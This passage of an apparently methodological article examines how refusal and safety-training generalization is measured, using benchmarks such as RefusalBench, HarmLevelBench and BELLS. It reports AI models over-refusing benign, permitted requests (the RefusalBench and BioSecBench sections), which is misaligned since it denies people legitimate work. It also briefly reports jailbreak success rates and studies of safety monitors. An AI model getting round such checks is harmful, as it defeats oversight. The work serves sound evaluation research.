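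For some pairs of test sets, models' accuracies on the two sets do not fall along a line. Models with 95 percent accuracy on tissue slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50 to 95 percent on slides from a new hospital. Miller and colleagues could only partly explain this spread. Selecting test items by one model's mistakes also distorts the pattern. ImageNet-A contains only images that the network ResNet-50 had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that weaker models scored near chance on it, while accuracy rose steeply among stronger ones. A held-out refusal set made only of requests that one model answered could show a similar pattern.

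### Models with different training data

Using a single line also assumes that the in-distribution set represents every model's training data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared image models trained on ImageNet with others trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. Each group seemed more robust when the other group's training dataset served as the in-distribution set. Its models scored lower on that unfamiliar set, so the line predicted lower scores for them on the new images.

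Shi and colleagues therefore predict the held-out score from two in-distribution scores, *x* and *y*, one for each source of training data:

expected held-out rate = σ(*w*₁ logit(*x*) + *w*₂ logit(*y*) + *c*).

This replaces the line with a plane. For models trained on LAION, another set of captioned images, the average effective robustness fell from 6.0 points to zero. The method requires knowing what data a model was trained on, which rules out most commercial chat models.

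No published work appears to apply effective robustness to refusal data. High refusal rates would be one obstacle, because a few answers can then change the logit a lot. If a model answers one of 300 requests instead of three, the logit of its refusal rate rises by 1.1, almost as much as the whole shift in the invented example. A model can also move up both axes by refusing everything.

### When the whole pool has the same blind spot

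Item difficulties and effective robustness both use the pool's behaviour as the baseline. Suppose the in-distribution set is about credit-card fraud, the held-out set is about insurance fraud, and the requests in both are equally severe and equally clear. Commonly used safety training data cover only credit-card fraud. Every model in the pool refuses 90 percent of the credit-card requests and 70 percent of the insurance requests, and a new model trained on the same data refuses at the same rates.

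A model trained on insurance fraud would refuse 90 percent of the insurance requests too, so the new model's 20-point gap is entirely a failure to generalize. But the pool's answers make those requests look harder by 1.35 on the logit scale, and matching on that difficulty reduces the gap to zero. If half the pool had trained on both topics, the pool would refuse 80 percent of the insurance requests, and about 10 points of the gap would remain. The corrected gap would therefore depend on what other developers had put in their training data.

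Spagliardi and colleagues warn that item parameters describe the models tested and are not intrinsic properties of the items. The models in a pool can easily share weaknesses. The 192 chat models in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* include 36 from Alibaba's Qwen family and several that other developers built on Meta's Llama. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on one leaderboard and 60 percent on another. More accurate models agreed more often on their mistakes. Neither leaderboard tested refusals, but shared safety data could have a similar effect on refusal tests.

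Difficulty for models can also differ greatly from difficulty for people. *RIDE* (2025) found that the difficulty of mathematics problems for 35 models correlated with human ratings at only 0.34, and at 0.28 when the pool contained only Qwen models.

Splitting the models at random won't reveal a weakness they all share. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, difficulties estimated from two random groups of 500 models had a correlation of 0.99. That shows the estimates are stable, but if every model had missed the same topic in training, questions on that topic would be rated as hard in both groups.

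A better check is to divide the pool of models by training data. Psychometricians call an item unfair to a group if the group's members do worse on it than equally able people outside the group, and they test for this with differential item functioning. The closest study for refusals, *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models of similar ability on HarmBench. A few requests favoured one developer, but most of these differences disappeared when models were matched on ability within the same kind of request. The result doesn't rule out a shared blind spot, because both developers may have neglected the same topics.

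To find one, an evaluator would need models known to have trained on the held-out source and others known not to have. The evaluator would also need to match the two groups on requests that both have trained on. If the ability score includes the held-out requests, a weakness on all of them lowers the score, which partly hides the weakness in the comparison. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) describes a related problem, that equating groups on ability is ill-defined when language itself affects overall performance.

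The safest choice is a pool of models that the evaluator trains. Small models trained on both sources can serve as the target-trained reference point, and small models trained only on the in-distribution source show how well ordinary safety training transfers. Suppose that all the models refuse 92 percent of the in-distribution set. On the held-out set, those trained on both sources refuse 84 percent, those trained only on the in-distribution source refuse 77.6 percent, and a new model refuses 72 percent. The new model's 20-point gap splits into 8 points of difficulty, 6.4 points of failure that is normal for this kind of training, and 5.6 points specific to the new model. A pool of released chat models can't separate the first two parts, but it can show whether one model transfers better than others with similar training data.

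## Experiments that hold severity or topic fixed

Reweighting, severity ratings and difficulty estimates all correct a comparison after the test sets have been built. Researchers can avoid part of the problem by writing prompts that differ in only one respect. Most studies that do this keep the task or topic the same and vary the severity, whereas a generalization test needs requests of equal severity on trained and untrained topics. The existing studies still show what can go wrong when researchers try to hold a trait fixed.

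### One task at three levels of risk

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 prompts about protein design, arranged in 47 bundles of three. The prompts in a bundle set the same task, such as designing a protein that binds tightly to a target, and differ mainly in the target. The benign version names a human protein, the borderline version names a protein from a dangerous pathogen such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and the dual-use version names a toxin or a protein from an organism under the strictest controls. Each model received every prompt five times, and a panel of judge models decided whether each response was a refusal.

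Holding the task fixed matters because refusals depend heavily on it. Even when the target was a harmless human protein, Anthropic's four models refused 10 percent of requests to predict a protein's structure and 84 percent of requests to design an enzyme. Comparing benign structure prediction with dual-use enzyme design would therefore mix the effect of risk with a large effect of the task. Within the bundles, the average refusal rate across all models rose from 20.0 percent for benign prompts to 33.6 percent for borderline and 41.8 percent for dual-use prompts.

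Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 percent on identical prompts. The table shows eight of the 19 models. Its last column covers a separate set of 15 prompts that have an openly harmful aim and no research purpose, which any well-aligned model should refuse.

| Model | Overall refusal rate | Benign | Dual-use | Dual-use minus benign | Should always refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 4 points | 100% |
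| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 23 points | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 67 points | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 79 points | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 20.7% | 4.3% | 42.1% | 38 points | 10.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 13 points | 96.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 2.7% | 0.4% | 6.8% | 6 points | 89.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0 points | 1.3% |

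The overall refusal rate misranks the models because it counts refusing a harmless prompt the same as refusing a dangerous one. Kimi K2.6 ranks first even though it refuses human-protein prompts almost as often as toxin prompts. Grok 4.20, which best separates the two, ranks seventh. Claude Opus 4.7 looks safer than 4.6 because its overall rate is 16 points higher, but the increase comes mainly from refusing benign prompts. Both versions refused every dual-use prompt, and 21 of the 23 prompts that only 4.7 refused were benign.

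The difference between dual-use and benign refusal rates is also an imperfect score. The dual-use prompts keep a legitimate research purpose, since a protein that binds a toxin could be the start of an antidote, and Weidener and colleagues concede that only independent experts could tell which of these refusals were warranted. Nemotron separates the tiers poorly but refuses most of the openly harmful prompts, so it may be treating the dual-use tasks as acceptable. GPT-5.4 Mini shows the opposite pattern, possibly in part because the 15 openly harmful prompts were scored by a search for refusal phrases, while the judges used for the tiers also counted deflections as refusals.

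The wording still varies somewhat within the bundles. In one published example, the benign version asks for tight binding and the dual-use version asks for even tighter binding. The dual-use version also describes its target as a toxin and a "select agent", the US government's term for the most tightly controlled pathogens and toxins. Severity and clarity therefore rise together, and a model could tell the tiers apart by reacting to the target's label.

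*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) shows what can happen without such labels. It pairs legitimate biology tasks with constructed threats written to avoid obvious warning terms. Models given the tasks directly refused the legitimate research more often than the threats. *BioTIER* (2026) lists FORTRESS and FalseReject, which also pair harmful and benign prompts. FORTRESS covers weapons, political violence and other crimes, and FalseReject covers 44 safety categories. These pairs test whether a model can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, not whether its refusals carry over to a new topic.

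A developer could adapt the bundles for that purpose by training a model on some of the eight kinds of protein task and testing it on the others. Every kind has equal numbers of benign, borderline and dual-use prompts, so the mix of risk would match, but the enzyme results suggest that difficulty would not.

### When only a word stays the same

The topic of graded prompts can easily change along with their severity, as it does in an earlier benchmark, *HarmLevelBench* (Belkhiter, Zizzo and Maffeis, 2024). It contains 56 short "how to" questions, with eight levels of harm for each of seven topics. The bomb questions stay on one subject, from a smoke bomb for a prank to a nuclear weapon. In four of the other series, the questions share little more than a word. The "kill" series moves from killing a Python script to killing a wasp, a dog and finally a president. The "hack" series begins with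 productivity tips, and the "shot" series covers photography, espresso and vaccination before firearms.

If a model answers the question about the script and refuses the one about the president, the difference could come from severity or from the change of subject from programming to murder. The levels also aren't comparable between topics. Level 8 should mean catastrophic and illegal harm, but the top "shot" question is about firing a gun at a target, which is often a legal sport. The food-theft series stays on topic, but it varies the thief's motive and the victim more than the amount of harm.

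Belkhiter and colleagues tested the questions on Vicuna 13B, an older open-weight model, with seven ways of asking. Human judges rated the attack successful for 34 percent of the plain questions and 100 percent of those using AutoDAN, an automated jailbreak. The researchers conclude that higher harm levels reduced success for simple attacks but had almost no effect on the most complex ones. However, if an attack always succeeds, its success rate cannot vary with severity. Each level also has only seven questions, so one answer changes its success rate by 14 percentage points. The lower four levels are legal and ethical by the benchmark's own definitions, so "attack success" is an odd term for answering those questions.

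### A grid of severity and attack type

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) presents BELLS, a benchmark that varies the severity of a request (benign, borderline or harmful) separately from its wording (direct or jailbroken). BELLS tests whether systems detect harmful requests, not whether chat models refuse them. A model can recognize a request as harmful and still answer it, as Mistral Large did with more than half of the requests it had classified as harmful.

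The 990 direct requests include 330 harmful ones, 30 in each of 11 categories. The results vary widely within this single cell of the grid. These are the percentages of direct harmful requests that four systems detected in four of the categories:

| System | Chemical, biological and nuclear | Malware and hacking | Disinformation | Expert advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100 | 96.7 | 70.0 | 30.0 |
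| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 100 | 70.0 | 20.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100 | 90.0 | 70.0 | 3.3 |
| LLM Guard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three are general chat models that received a short instruction to label each request as harmful or benign. LLM Guard is a specialized filter, and it missed nearly all direct requests in every category. Each category has only 30 requests, so a figure such as GPT-4's 30 percent has a margin of error of about 16 points, but the difference between weapons and expert advice is far larger.

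Human reviewers had agreed that all of these requests were harmful. The three-level BELLS scale puts a request for professional advice at the same level as one for a chemical weapon. Two test sets made entirely of "harmful" requests would therefore match on this scale but could differ greatly in severity, ambiguity and difficulty.

Another weakness of the severity axis is that its levels come from different sources. Mariaccia and colleagues took nearly all the borderline requests from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, but they took the harmful ones from several datasets and wrote some themselves. A change in detection between these levels could therefore come from the source as well as the severity. This is the reverse of the problem with the generalization gap, where a difference in severity can be mistaken for an effect of the source. The comparison between direct and jailbroken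 prompts is less affected, because each jailbroken prompt is a rewrite of a direct one and asks for the same thing.

### Harm category as a stand-in for severity

In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) found that safety monitors, which flag harmful requests before a model answers, were more likely to flag requests that Gemma-4-31B refused than requests it answered. Severity could explain this difference if Gemma answered the milder requests and the monitors flagged the more severe ones. To rule this out, Karne split the dataset by harm category, as researchers sometimes do when a dataset has no severity ratings.

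The check covered indirectly worded versions of 647 harmful requests in eight categories. For each category, Karne divided the share of refused requests that four monitors flagged by the share of answered requests that they flagged. The pooled ratio was above 1 in all eight categories, ranging from 1.13 to 1.88. The ratio for a single monitor was below 1 in four of the 32 combinations of monitor and category. Chance could explain these four, because three were in the two smallest categories, with 37 and 21 requests, and the fourth was 0.97.

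The result makes it unlikely that a difference between categories produced the pattern. The eight ratios, weighted by size, average 1.56, the same as the ratio for the full set, so adjusting for category changes almost nothing. But a difference in severity within categories could still have produced the pattern. "Violence and weapons", for example, can include both a bar fight and a massacre.

A hypothetical category shows how much this could matter. Suppose it has 50 mild and 50 severe requests, and the model answers 80 percent of the mild ones and 20 percent of the severe ones. A monitor flags 30 percent of mild requests and 70 percent of severe ones, whether or not the model would answer them. Of the 50 answered requests, 40 are mild and 10 severe, and the monitor flags 19. Of the 50 refused requests, 10 are mild and 40 severe, and it flags 31. The monitor therefore flags refused requests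 1.63 times as often as answered ones, only because refusal and flagging both depend on severity. If every category looked like this, splitting the results by category would not change the ratio.

The same applies to a generalization gap, because two test sets with equal shares of violence, fraud and malware can still differ greatly in severity within each category. Splitting by category is a useful check, mainly against differences in subject, but it doesn't replace ratings.

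### Comparing each response with its own prompt

Human severity ratings allow a finer comparison. Hu and colleagues paired 1,250 prompts with responses from GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 and scored prompts and responses separately on a four-level severity scale. The response was less severe than the prompt in 61 percent of pairs, equally severe in 36 percent and more severe in 3 percent.

This split depends on the mix of prompts. The set includes 396 harmless prompts, whose severity can't fall any further. Of these, 364 received harmless responses, which make up most of the 36 percent where severity stayed the same. Among the 854 harmful prompts, severity fell in 89 percent of cases, stayed the same in 10 percent and rose in 1 percent. Harmless prompts also accounted for 32 of the 40 increases. In one, a neutral sentence about a historical torture device led to a description of the injuries it caused.

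A second test by Hu and colleagues shows how much the proportion of harmless prompts can change the overall result. They ran six models on 600 prompts from public benchmarks and used GPT-5 instead of people to rate the responses. Severity fell in only 41 percent of pairs, 20 points lower than in the first test. Among harmful prompts alone, it fell in 87 percent of pairs, less than 3 points below the first test. The two tests also used different models and raters, so their figures aren't strictly comparable, but most of the apparent 20-point drop probably came from the larger share of harmless prompts.

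Hu and colleagues addressed the same problem when comparing GPT-4 with GPT-5.1. In the first test, GPT-4 had answered 289 of the prompts and GPT-5.1 the other 961, so instead of comparing the raw results, they standardized both models to the same mix of prompt severity, the adjustment described earlier for two test sets. The estimated share of harmful responses was 11.8 percent for GPT-4 and 11.2 percent for GPT-5.1, and the 95 percent interval for the difference ran from −3.7 to +5.1 points. The study applies severity reweighting to safety data, but it compares two models, not an in-distribution set with a held-out one.

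### What safety-training studies do instead

Searches of the research literature found no study of how safety training generalizes that matches or reweights its in-distribution and held-out sets by severity or difficulty, though one may exist. Recent papers on safety methods usually take the held-out set from other public benchmarks and control for other variables.

*Chain of Risk* (2026), which steers a model's internal activations towards safer answers, draws its in-distribution prompts from seven datasets and its held-out prompts from four others. It filters both sets in the same way, removing non-English prompts, prompts of unusual length and near-duplicates. This makes the sets more alike in form but not necessarily in severity, since prompts about a petty scam and a bomb plot can both pass the filters. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports how often the trained model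 assigns a higher probability to the better of two responses on its in-distribution set. On three outside benchmarks, it reports the rate of harmful responses. The difference between these two measures would be meaningless, so there is no gap to correct.

Some held-out sets are harder by design. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) reports generalization gaps for several training methods, but one of its held-out sets consists of in-distribution prompts turned into harder instructions. A larger gap on that set could come from unfamiliarity or from the extra difficulty.

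*HyperSafe* (2026) presents a method for restoring safety in fine-tuned models, and its results show how much harmful rates can differ between ordinary benchmarks. With the Llama Guard 4 filter, which the paper uses as a comparison, harmful rates were 6.5 percent on AdvBench, 6.7 percent on HEx-PHI and 53.6 percent on BeaverTails. BeaverTails is the in-distribution set for HyperSafe and the other two are held-out, so a method that performed like the filter would look about 47 percentage points safer on the held-out sets. HyperSafe itself had average harmful rates of 0.1 percent or less on all three sets. When rates are this low on every set, reweighting can't produce much of a gap, and evaluators should instead check whether the method also refuses harmless requests.

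A few papers include one part of a matched design. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) splits each benchmark's prompts about 60 to 40, which gives both parts a similar mix, but the paper notes that this doesn't measure transfer to a different kind of prompt. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports refusals by harm category before and after training, to show that a few easy categories did not produce the whole improvement. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) holds out a topic with unusual care. It removes parts of a model using examples from one harm category and tests the effect on another, after using a judge model to exclude examples that belong to both categories and checking the rest by hand.

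### A matched experiment

A study that combined these parts could measure the like-for-like gap directly. Suppose a team picks 12 pairs of related topics, such as credit-card fraud and insurance fraud, and randomly assigns one topic from each pair to group A and the other to group B. Writers then produce requests in pairs, one per topic, that have the same form, are equally open about their purpose, and involve roughly the same level of harm. For example, a user might ask how to dispute a genuine $300 card payment as fraudulent in one request, and how to claim $300 from an insurer for a phone that was never stolen in the other.

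The team needs far more pairs than it will test. If the writers produce 1,800 pairs, the team can draw 600 at random for testing and train on the rest, so the in-distribution test requests come from the same source as the training data. As in the study of harm categories, the team has to remove requests that belong to both topics, such as an insurance claim for a fraudulent card payment. It also has to remove near-duplicates of training requests, which would make the in-distribution set too easy.

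Ten raters then score each test request with the three-question protocol described earlier. The team drops any pair whose two requests differ in average severity by more than a set amount, say 2 points out of 10, and any pair with a request that most raters think a model should answer. Because the same people wrote both halves to the same instructions, neither half starts out milder, so noisy ratings shouldn't favour one half as they did with ImageNet-v2. New raters score the remaining pairs to check that they match in severity. At the pay rates in *PLURIHARMS*, all these ratings would cost about $5,000 before platform fees.

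Before any safety training, the team runs the base model on both halves in several plain prompt formats, with ten answers per request. If the model refuses 45 percent of the A requests and 30 percent of the B requests, the pairs still differ in some way the raters missed, or the pretraining data contain more refusals on the A topics. The judge should label incoherent answers separately.

The team can also measure the probability the base model assigns to a standard refusal, which doesn't require generating an answer. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) used this measure on a chat model to sort rewrites of the same examples into four levels. The chat model's actual refusal rates at these levels were 6, 18, 49 and 88 percent, so the measure tracked its behaviour well. It is uncertain whether the measure works as well on a base model.

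Next, the team trains two copies of the model, one to refuse the A requests and the other to refuse the B requests. Both also train on harmless requests from both groups, so that they can't succeed by refusing every mention of fraud. Each test request is now in-distribution for one copy and held-out for the other. Suppose the results are:

| | Refusals on A requests | Refusals on B requests | Generalization gap |
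|---|---|---|---|
| Copy trained on A | 94% | 80% | 14 points |
| Copy trained on B | 82% | 86% | 4 points |

If the B requests are harder for both copies by the same number of points, that number is added to the first gap and subtracted from the second. The average of the two gaps, 9 points, is then the failure to generalize, and the remaining difference in difficulty is 5 points. Because the matched pairs keep this difference small, the result depends less on the choice to measure in percentage points.

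The team should publish its analysis plan before training. The main result would be the average of the two gaps, with a margin of error that reflects variation between topics as well as between requests. The plan should state how small a gap has to be to count as good generalization. If that limit is 5 points, the whole 95 percent interval has to lie below it, because a small study could find "no significant gap" only because its estimate is imprecise. Results by severity level and the change from the base model would be secondary.

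With one copy, about 480 pairs would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 90 to 85 percent if outcomes within a pair have a correlation of 0.3. If the outcomes are uncorrelated, about 680 pairs would be needed. Both figures assume the gap is similar across topics. If the gap varies widely, adding topics will help more than adding pairs on the same topics.

Finally, the team could run both copies on an ordinary public benchmark. If the average gap there were 22 points instead of 9, the other 13 would come from everything the matched pairs hold fixed, such as severity, ambiguity and style, and from topics further from the training data. Rating the benchmark's requests on the same scales and reweighting them would show how many of the 13 points come from severity and ambiguity.
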